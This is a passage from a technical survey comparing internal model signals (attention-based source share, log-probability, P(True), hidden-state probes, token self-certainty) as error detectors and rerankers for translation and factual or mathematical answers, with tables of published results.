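| Translation | Correct | Other errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 27% | 53% |
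| Chosen by ALTI+ | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Chosen by COMET-QE | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Chosen by LaBSE | 56% | 28% | 16% |

ALTI+ removed as many hallucinations as COMET-QE without using an external model, and the two did not differ significantly in correct translations. LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations than either.

Neither replacement experiment had people judge a random pick from the ten alternatives, so much of the improvement may have come from translating again rather than from how the system chose among them. Both experiments also used a single model and a single language pair.

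### Uncertainty as quality estimation in 2025

More recent work has extended these signals to language models and to single words. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten signals locate the wrong words in a translation, using three models and 12 translation directions. They report average precision, which rises towards 1 as a signal ranks more of the wrong words above the right ones.

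In one of Sarti and colleagues' three datasets, random scores would reach 0.34. Log-probability reached 0.43, and its variance across ten dropout runs reached 0.47, slightly above the trained metric XCOMET in its usual form (0.42 to 0.43). Measures of how widely attention was spread did little or no better than chance. XCOMET improved to between 0.54 and 0.56 when its estimated error probabilities were used instead of its yes-or-no labels, so the trained metric contained more information than any internal signal.

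Dropout gave the best internal signals in that study, but Aya23, the only large language model tested, has no dropout in its layers. Its best remaining signal was the spread of its output probabilities, which scored 0.10, compared with 0.05 for chance.

Training can also make a model's probabilities follow translation quality more closely. Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, did this with Gemma-3-12B for their entry in that year's WMT quality estimation task. They collected 16 translations of each source text from GPT-4o-mini, scored them with the largest version of CometKiwi, and trained Gemma to make its log-probabilities correlate with those scores. In an earlier English–German test, another model trained this way agreed with human ratings better than a smaller version of CometKiwi did. The method needs no new human ratings, but it depends indirectly on the ones used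 to train CometKiwi.

Wu and Monz also found that the score was significantly higher for translations that the scoring model had generated itself. Beam search favours outputs to which the model assigns high probability, so a score based on the same probabilities will be high for them whether or not they are good. Their evidence came from preliminary tests, because the organisers had not yet published a description of the official test set. They expect the problem to affect most metrics based on a model's uncertainty. A probability score is therefore a poor way to choose between answers from several models if one of those models supplies the score.

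### Asking the model, or reading its hidden states

For factual questions, researchers have added two signals that target correctness more directly. One is P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True) and found that it improved when the model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one.

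The same paper trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. P(IK) can identify questions the model is likely to get wrong, but it doesn't refer to any particular answer, so it would give every candidate the same score and be useless for reranking.

A linear probe uses the hidden states instead. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in detail. Its probe has the form given at the start, *p* = σ(*w*<sup>⊤</sup>*h* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *h* is the hidden state after the model has processed a question and an answer together.

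Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over the labelled answers:

$$-\big[c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *w*<sup>⊤</sup>*h* + *b* is 2, then *p* is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the answer is right and about 2.1 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes cost the most.

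The training set had 2,000 questions for each of three language models. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician, and each came with one right and one wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. If the model doesn't know the answer, its hidden states may contain nothing that separates right from wrong, and the probe could learn an unrelated pattern. They trained a probe on every layer and kept the one that did best on about 200 other questions.

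Every right answer in the training set was the model's greedy answer, and every wrong one came from sampling at a high temperature, so a probe could reduce its loss just by recognising answers to which the model assigns high probability. More generally, a probe can learn any feature that happens to separate the right and wrong answers in its training set, and that feature may not work on other kinds of questions.

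One of their examples suggests that the probe learned more than probability. The question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Scores from the model Gemma 2 9B were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Probability, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
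| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | 0.041 | almost 0 | 0.002 |

Both probability scores rank BMW first. P(True) does not distinguish Volvo Buses from BMW Group. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, but it gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, so a rule that accepted only answers above 50% would have rejected them all. The researchers chose this example to illustrate how the signals differ, so it does not show how often a probe ranks answers correctly.

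### A false answer can look normal from inside

ALTI+ works because a source sentence, unlike a factual question, contains the evidence for the right output. A translation model that stops using the source has almost certainly gone wrong, so a low source share is a sign of error even when the right translation is unknown. However, the false answer "BMW" is closely connected to its question, which contains the name "B58". A measure of how much an answer draws on the question could easily score "BMW" as highly as the correct answer, "Volvo Buses".

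The translation results already show this limit. Guerreiro and colleagues did not count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, because the model is still translating that part of the source, though incorrectly. In Dale and colleagues' plots, the distributions of ALTI+ and log-probability scores for ordinary errors, including these, looked much like those for correct translations. A false factual answer is usually more like a mistranslated name than a hallucinated sentence about friendly hotel staff.

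Log-probability and disagreement should still detect some false answers, because a model that is guessing will probably spread its probability over several answers and change its answer from one sample to the next. They may miss the self-consistent errors described earlier, since those answers can be both probable and stable. Source share could also help when a question comes with a passage to answer from. It might show that the model ignored the passage, but it would not measure whether the passage was true.

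A probe could in principle catch a confident falsehood, but only if the hidden states distinguish it from the truth. The hidden states did so in the Volvo example. In the City of Culture example, however, a probe scored the wrong answer, York, as probably right.

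## Why can a good detector of errors be a poor selector?

Researchers usually judge an internal signal by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions. A reranker only compares answers to the same question, and a signal that separates answers very well across questions can be useless for that.

### Two questions, twenty answers

The usual measure is AUROC, which Yehuda and colleagues reported as AUC. It is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Pooled AUROC draws the two answers from the whole collection, so they usually belong to different questions. Within-question AUROC draws both from the same question, and it leaves out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong because they contain no such pair.

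*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how much a probe's ability to detect errors can differ from its ability to select answers. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the first and one on the second. The probe gives every answer to the first question a score of 1 and every answer to the second a score of 0.

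The ten right answers and ten wrong ones form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the right answer comes from the first question and the wrong one from the second, so the probe orders them correctly. In 18, both answers come from the same question and tie. In the last pair, the right answer comes from the second question and the wrong one from the first, so the probe orders them incorrectly. Each tie counts as half, so pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each question every pair is a tie, so within-question AUROC is 0.50. The probe shows which question the model can answer, but a reranker using it would have to pick among the answers to each question at random.

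Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where *λ* is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. Here *λ* is 0.18, and it shrinks quickly as a test grows. With 100 such questions, half easy and half hard, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs share a question. Ordering those 900 perfectly instead of at random would raise pooled AUROC by less than 0.002. If a test uses one answer per question, *λ* is zero, and the result contains no information about selection at all. On mixed data, pooled AUROC can even rank two methods in the wrong order, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out.

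A well-calibrated confidence score can still be a poor selector. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated, but two answers to the same question would always get the same score.

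Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC on real data. Bulut scored each attempt at a mathematics problem by the success rate of the model's other attempts at that problem. Across 192,315 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1, this score had a pooled AUROC of 0.873, although it used neither the text of the problem nor the solution. Published probes for reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that predictors that followed an AI agent's run scored 0.73 to 0.75 when the tasks were pooled, but only 0.50 to 0.54 among runs of the same task.

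### Well calibrated, but no better than a vote

Xi and colleagues, whose probe scored the wrong answer York as probably right, measured both kinds of ranking on factual questions. They trained the probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. As noted earlier, the probe was far better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. They then used it as a reranker, returning the highest-scoring of 32 answers from Qwen3-14B:

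| Questions | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Single answer | Probe's choice | Majority vote | Perfect reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 72.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 26.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 44.0% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

The AUROC and single-answer figures come from a separate set of ten answers per question. On TriviaQA the probe achieved about a third of the possible gain, slightly more than the vote. On NQ-open it gained less than two points out of a possible 25, while the vote gained five. With the second model, Ministral-3-8B, the vote did better than the probe on three of the four collections. The choice of layer made little difference. Across Qwen's 40 layers, the answers selected with the probe on TriviaQA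 were right 74.8% to 77.8% of the time.

Across all questions that had both right and wrong answers, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Scoring each answer by how often it appeared among the ten gave 0.637 and 0.669. The probe therefore ranked answers about as well as counting did, which explains why it nearly tied with voting.

A rough calculation shows how little a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 helps with selection. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. If one of ten answers is right, the probe picks it about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. If nine of the ten are right, the probe still picks the wrong one about 4% of the time. Using the probe instead of a majority vote would therefore fix some errors and introduce others. The vote would always get the second question right, but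 it would get the first wrong unless the wrong answers differed from one another.

Ordinary training can produce such a probe, because recognising the question is enough to lower the training loss a great deal. If a model gets half its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A probe that outputs 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the question has a loss of 0.33, even though it gives every answer to the same question the same score. The probe can learn nothing more from a question whose answers are all right or all wrong, which was the case for about three quarters of the test questions for both models.

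Another experiment by Xi and colleagues supports this reading. They trained the two models to state the probe's score as their own confidence, using either each answer's own score or the average score of all the answers to the same question. Averaging, which discards the differences between answers to the same question, made the stated confidence more accurate. On the three collections not used in training, it lowered the calibration error from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral.

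Signals based on output probabilities have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of certainty, all based on how strongly a model favours its most probable next tokens, with five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. For every model and every measure, average certainty was better at identifying which questions a model could answer than which of its answers to the same question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was close to useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Certainty was also higher for digits, symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words, so the format of an answer can change its average score.

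### What remains when difficulty is no help?

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues had two models, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, answer each TriviaQA question ten times. They kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time, so that recognising a question as easy or hard would not help predict whether an answer to it was right.

They used a type of probe from earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell, which had done well on artificial statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". For Llama 2, the probe on the best layer classified 83% of those statements correctly. Accuracy was 77% when the false statements were ones the model itself found plausible. On each model's own trivia answers, accuracy was 59% for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT, compared with about 50% for guessing.

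These are old, small models, and classifying answers is not quite the same as ranking them. A probe might rank the answers to each question correctly, but with the boundary between right and wrong at a different score for each question. A single threshold would then make the probe look worse at ranking than it is. Servedio and colleagues adjusted the threshold, which did not improve the average results, but they did not set a separate threshold for each question.

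Bulut avoided the threshold problem by ranking attempts at the same mathematics problem. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced 256 solutions to each of 128 problems. A probe that read the hidden states of the first four tokens reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed at chance level at every point tested in the first 512 tokens. A finished solution may contain more evidence than its opening, so this result applies more to early prediction than to reranking.

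When a probe does separate right from wrong answers to the same question, it may be relying on something simpler than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which supplied the early example of a probe as a reranker, tests this on logic questions. The probe scored each answer from its first 48 tokens, before the model had stated a conclusion. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. A classifier that counted the words in the same text did so 75% of the time.

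In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer would reach its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise. It seems to have detected answers in which the model was rushing to a conclusion. On school mathematics problems, the probe scored the right answer higher in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with chance.

The study's reranking trial, described at the start, raises the same doubt. The selector that saw only surface features could match the probe on the set of 39 lists because 34 of them contained an answer with no readable conclusion. Length and the presence of a final-answer line were enough to avoid that answer, and in 26 of the 34 lists, avoiding it guaranteed a right choice.

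On the 32 lists with only readable answers, the surface selector was right 24 times, three fewer than the probe. That difference could easily be luck, since the 95% interval runs from six percentage points in the surface selector's favour to 25 in the probe's. The hidden states may contain something useful beyond the surface features, but 32 lists are too few to establish it.

However, Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe ranked the two right answers to the Volvo question first, report much stronger selection. The next section examines their results.

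### Training on answers to the same question

One remedy is to train the probe only on comparisons between answers to the same question. The ranking probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* scores a pair of answers *A* and *B* as

$$s(A, B) = w^{\top}(h_A - h_B),$$

where *h<sub>A</sub>* and *h<sub>B</sub>* are their hidden states. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the answer. The question part is the same for *A* and *B*, so the subtraction removes it, and the probe cannot lower its training loss by recognising easy questions. At selection time nothing changes, because *s*(*A*, *B*) is simply the score of *A* minus the score of *B*. The reranker can still score each answer separately and return the highest.

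On candidate answers collected from public datasets, this probe chose one of the best in the list about 64% of the time, compared with 28% for a random choice. But many of the wrong candidates were right answers that someone had deliberately corrupted. In a small test on the model's own answers to 16 questions, ranking probes did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.48. Artificial mistakes are easier to produce in quantity, but a probe trained on them may not detect the mistakes a model actually makes.

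Bulut tried something similar with a model's own solutions, subtracting each problem's average hidden state before training the probe. Within-problem AUROC was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32, and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so a length measure might have caught them.

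Servedio and colleagues trained their probes on questions with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so their low scores are also relevant to this remedy. Removing the shortcut makes the training goal match the reranker's task, but the hidden states may not contain a strong enough signal to replace the shortcut.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Translation metrics show the same weakness when ranking several good translations of one text. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, cited earlier for how rarely standard metrics find the best of eight translations, also reports that their full rankings are close to random. Wu and colleagues used 198 English texts with Chinese translations and 200 with Russian ones. For each text, they drew eight translations at random from up to 18 systems and compared each scorer's ranking with expert ratings.

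They report the agreement as a Kendall correlation, *τ*, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The quantity (1 + *τ*)/2 is then the share of pairs in the right order, with ties counting as half, so it can be read like a within-question AUROC:

| Scorer | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, largest version | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| CometKiwi-23, largest version | 52.6% | 54.3% |
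| GPT-4o-mini, in pairs | 58.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4, in pairs | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, in pairs | 61.2% | 65.3% |

The metrics scored each translation separately, while the language models compared every pair of translations of the same text and named the better one or declared a tie. The translation with the most wins minus losses ranked first. Reading both translations together lets the judge look directly at the places where they differ, which subtracting two probe scores does not.

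Language models can favour whichever translation they read first, so the team ran each comparison in both orders. For Chinese, the older Gemini-2.5-Flash gave inconsistent verdicts between the two orders on about half the pairs, while Gemini-3.5-Flash did so on about 13%. Reasoning before judging made little difference to the stronger models. The procedure takes a lot of computation, since eight candidates need 56 comparisons and 32 would need 992.

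The advantage may not come from comparing translations in pairs, because the judges are general language models, probably much larger than the metrics, and the study did not have them score translations one at a time. The candidates also came from different systems, so the result may not carry over to samples from a single model, which can be more alike. For factual questions, the judge would also lack the evidence that a source text provides.

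### Weighting votes by confidence

Another remedy combines a weak score with the vote instead of replacing it. Taubenfeld and colleagues give each sampled answer *a<sub>i</sub>* a confidence score *c<sub>i</sub>* and return the answer with the largest total weight:

$$\hat{a} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{a} \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}.$$

The constant *T* controls how much confidence matters. If *T* is very large, all the weights are nearly equal and the result is a majority vote. If *T* is very small, the result is the most confident sample's answer, as in best-of-N sampling.

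In the earlier example, a model names Sydney as Australia's capital five times, Canberra four times and Melbourne once. Canberra wins the weighted vote if its answers carry, on average, more than 1.25 times the weight of the Sydney answers. If the shares and average weights stay the same, Canberra also wins with 1,000 samples, whereas a plain vote becomes more likely to return Sydney. But if the model is more confident when it says Sydney, weighting increases the wrong answer's lead.

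Even a perfect ranking of the samples may not lead to the right answer when their scores are used as weights in a vote. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five samples give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a weight of 2. The correct sample has the highest score, but its answer loses the vote by 4 to 2.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the method with nine open models on four sets of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions. They tried four kinds of confidence and measured how often each scored the right one of two answers to the same question higher:

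| Kind of confidence | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher | Samples a plain vote needs to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated of the four scores was the least useful. Ranking the scores by how well they ordered answers to the same question gave the same order as ranking them by usefulness, but with just four scores, this match is only suggestive. Weighting votes by P(True) cut the number of samples needed by almost half, even though P(True) ordered only 62% of answer pairs correctly. With ten samples, this weighting improved accuracy over plain voting by only about 1% in relative terms.

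The benefit over voting is less certain on factual questions. Xi and colleagues took the version of Qwen3-14B that they had trained to state the probe's scores and drew 16 answers to each TriviaQA question. The most confident answer was right 77.8% of the time, the winner of a plain vote 78.6% and the winner of a weighted vote 79.1%. A perfect reranker would have reached 87.2%. Weighting was clearly better than trusting the highest score, but its lead over the plain vote was within the margin of error. Althoubi also found no reliable gain over plain voting with Qwen3 models.

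Weighting cannot help when every sample gives the same wrong answer, and agreement among samples does not reliably show that their answer is right. In all 12 settings tested, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between how much a model's samples agreed and whether their majority answer was right, but the correlation was never above 0.6.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's certainty near the start of a response already reflects how hard the question is, while the weaker evidence about whether the answer is right lies mostly near the end. Their method therefore uses early certainty to decide how many responses to generate and late certainty to weight the votes. It generated 82.4% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 256 responses because it estimated which questions needed more samples. Weighting the votes raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%, though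 the gain varied from model to model.

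## How much more truthful are answers chosen by internal signals?

Choosing answers with a probe has made language models slightly more accurate on factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues had three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer each of about 1,700 questions 1,000 times. On average across the models, the answers the researchers' probes chose were right 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for majority votes and 21.2% for greedy answers.

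### Knowledge as a ranking

The main aim of the experiment was to find out whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score *S* ranks possible answers to a question *q* about it. If Ω is the set of all pairs of one right answer *a* and one wrong answer *ã*, then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

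where the bracketed term counts 1 if the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. This is within-question AUROC, except that a tie earns nothing.

A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, as P(True) does, and internal if it can also use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score. The Volvo question had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of the whole answer ordered three pairs correctly, the length-adjusted probability ordered two, P(True) ordered five, and the probe ordered all eight.

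The probe had the highest *K* for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of P(True), which was always the best external score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The definition covers every possible external score, but the experiment tried only three, so a better one could narrow the gap.

### Where the right answers were lost

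The share of questions that each method got right was:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe, true answer added to the list | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
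| Perfect reranker | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

The probe outperformed likelihood by 1.4 percentage points. The comparison leaves out selection by P(True), which ranked answers better than likelihood did, so the probe's lead over the best external score may be even smaller.

Gemma had the widest gap in *K*, but its probe improved on greedy decoding by only one point. *K* rises with each correctly ordered pair, whereas a selector succeeds only if a right answer outscores all the wrong ones.

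For 55.7% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right, which is a failure of coverage. For another 20.6%, at least one answer was right, but the probe chose a wrong one. Its selection accuracy on questions with at least one right answer was therefore 53.5% (23.7/44.3), compared with 49.7% for the majority vote.

Gekhman and colleagues then added the true answer wherever it was missing, much as Hasan and colleagues had added human translations to their lists. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. In the milder Volvo example, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", which the probe ranked first, but it did write "Volvo", which also counted as right.

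Gekhman and colleagues emphasise these unreachable answers, but better selection could in principle improve accuracy more than reaching them would. Adding the true answers to the lists raised the probe's accuracy by 8.3 points, while a perfect choice from the original lists would have raised it by 20.6. Probably no internal signal could achieve all of that larger gain, because some right answers among 1,000 samples will be lucky guesses, and the hidden states may contain nothing that distinguishes these from wrong guesses.

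The perfect reranker's score may also be slightly too high, because another language model graded the answers and sometimes accepted wrong ones. A human check found that 91% to 100% of the accepted answers were correct, depending on the kind of question. A question counts as covered if the grader accepts any of its 1,000 answers, so a single mistaken acceptance can raise the score.

### Why other probes looked weaker

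Xi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about probes as selectors, but part of their test used questions from EntityQuestions, the same collection that Gekhman and colleagues used. The two sets of results are closer than the conclusions suggest:

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, 7 to 9 billion parameters, no separate reasoning | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
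| Training questions | 2,000 of the same four kinds as the test | 10,000 from TriviaQA |
| Training answers | One right and one wrong per question, where the greedy answer was right | The model's own sampled answers |
| Where the probe reads | After the answer | Just before the answer |
| Candidates | 1,000 | 32 |
| Random or single answer | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Probe | 23.7% | 31.5% |
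| Perfect reranker | 44.3% | 44.7% |

Gekhman and colleagues' probes achieved about 34% of the possible gain over a random or single answer, and Xi and colleagues' probe achieved about 27%. They beat the majority vote by 1.7 and 0.9 points, respectively. But Xi and colleagues' probe did worse than the vote on NQ-open and SimpleQA, which Gekhman and colleagues did not test.

The training answers may explain some of the remaining difference. Gekhman and colleagues took both answers from questions that the model knew, which made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising familiar questions. They did not compare this with ordinary training, so we don't know how much it helped. Their probe also had an easier task because its training questions were of the same kinds as the test questions, and it had access to the finished answer.

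Servedio and colleagues' low accuracies came from older models, which may encode less about whether an answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues used no model larger than 9 billion parameters because of the cost of generating and grading so many answers. Xi and colleagues' 2026 study, the closest later test on reasoning models, found a smaller advantage.

### Which mistakes can a probe correct?

An earlier study suggests that probes help most when the model has no clear preference for the right answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) first examined which token a probe should read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the answer is "Hartford", but many earlier probes read the last token of the whole response. Reading the answer itself raised AUROC for detecting errors on TriviaQA from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from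 0.81 to 0.83 for Llama 3 8B. These figures come from comparing answers to different questions.

In a test of selection, the probe chose one of 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy improved overall on trivia, mathematics and a test of how models resolve pronouns. On trivia, the gain was minimal where the model was mostly right, but it reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often, or gave more than ten different answers.

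The large gains call for some caution. If at least half the samples give the same wrong answer, a majority vote is wrong by definition, so almost any other method will look better on those questions. The result for questions the model mostly got right is more informative, because a poor selector would have replaced many right answers there. Sorting questions into these groups requires an answer key, so the relevant gain in practice is the one over all questions.

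Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a measure based on the model's output alone, the lowest raw score (logit) among the answer's tokens. Transfer was better between tasks that use similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Their evaluation also counted a probe as successful if it consistently ranked wrong answers above right ones. Such a probe carries information, but a reranker that chose the answers it scored highest would pick the worst ones. A selector trained on trivia therefore needs to be tested on legal or medical questions before anyone uses it for them.

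### Does selection need the hidden states?

Some of what a probe finds may already be available in the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

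A probe on one model's hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Simply subtracting the model's logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES" gave 0.887. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the threshold above zero raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.980 for the logit difference and 0.989 for the probe.

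A reranker would not need the new threshold, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. This result concerns logic problems that supply all the evidence, so it doesn't overturn the findings on facts, where probes beat the similar score P(True). But it makes P(True) an important baseline for any probe. Villuri and colleagues found that, for answers that models wrote freely, ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data.

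There is separate evidence that a model's hidden states hold information about its accuracy on factual questions that another model's states lack. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own, largely because the models tended to succeed on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better for facts but no better for mathematics. This difference is a reason not to assume that results on mathematics hold for facts, although these probes cannot rank candidate answers because they use only the question.

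### Token confidence on reasoning problems

Other methods use the generator's confidence in each token and need no training. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(j)\big),$$

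where *T* is the length of the output, *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and *p<sub>t</sub>*(*j*) is the probability of token *j* at step *t*. The score is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the probability concentrates on a few.

On four sets of mathematics and code-reasoning problems, the most self-certain answer from Llama 3.1 8B was right 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 46.0% for greedy decoding and 56.2% for a majority vote. Kang and colleagues also combined self-certainty with voting. They ranked the *N* answers by self-certainty and gave the answer in place *r* a vote of (*N* − *r* + 1)<sup>*p*</sup>, which raised accuracy slightly to 56.5% with the best value of *p*. Self-certainty is more useful for writing programs, where the outputs rarely match and a vote is impossible. It beat greedy decoding on program writing for both models tested.

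DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looks for weak stretches in a long chain of reasoning. One version averages confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, keeps the most confident 10% of the chains and takes a weighted vote among them. With 512 chains per problem, the results on two mathematics competitions were:

| Model | Competition | Single answer | Majority vote | DeepConf |
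|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Each set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The rise to 99.9% and the fall to 88.9% are each a change of about one problem. Only DeepSeek-8B's gain on HMMT, about four problems, is much larger. Another version of DeepConf stops unpromising chains early and generated up to 84.7% fewer tokens.

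The confidence score may partly measure length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a version of DeepConf that scores each chain by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. Longer chains have more chances to contain a low-confidence stretch, and they are also more often wrong. On competition mathematics, the score had a within-question AUROC of 0.585, compared with 0.715 for preferring shorter chains. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance.

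Mallappa's study used one small model with 16 chains per problem. On the competition problems, the majority vote was right 92.0% of the time and a perfect reranker would have reached 92.5%, so DeepConf had almost no room to improve accuracy. On school mathematics, the vote was right 91.0% of the time and a perfect reranker would have reached 98.0%, but no score gave a consistent gain there either.

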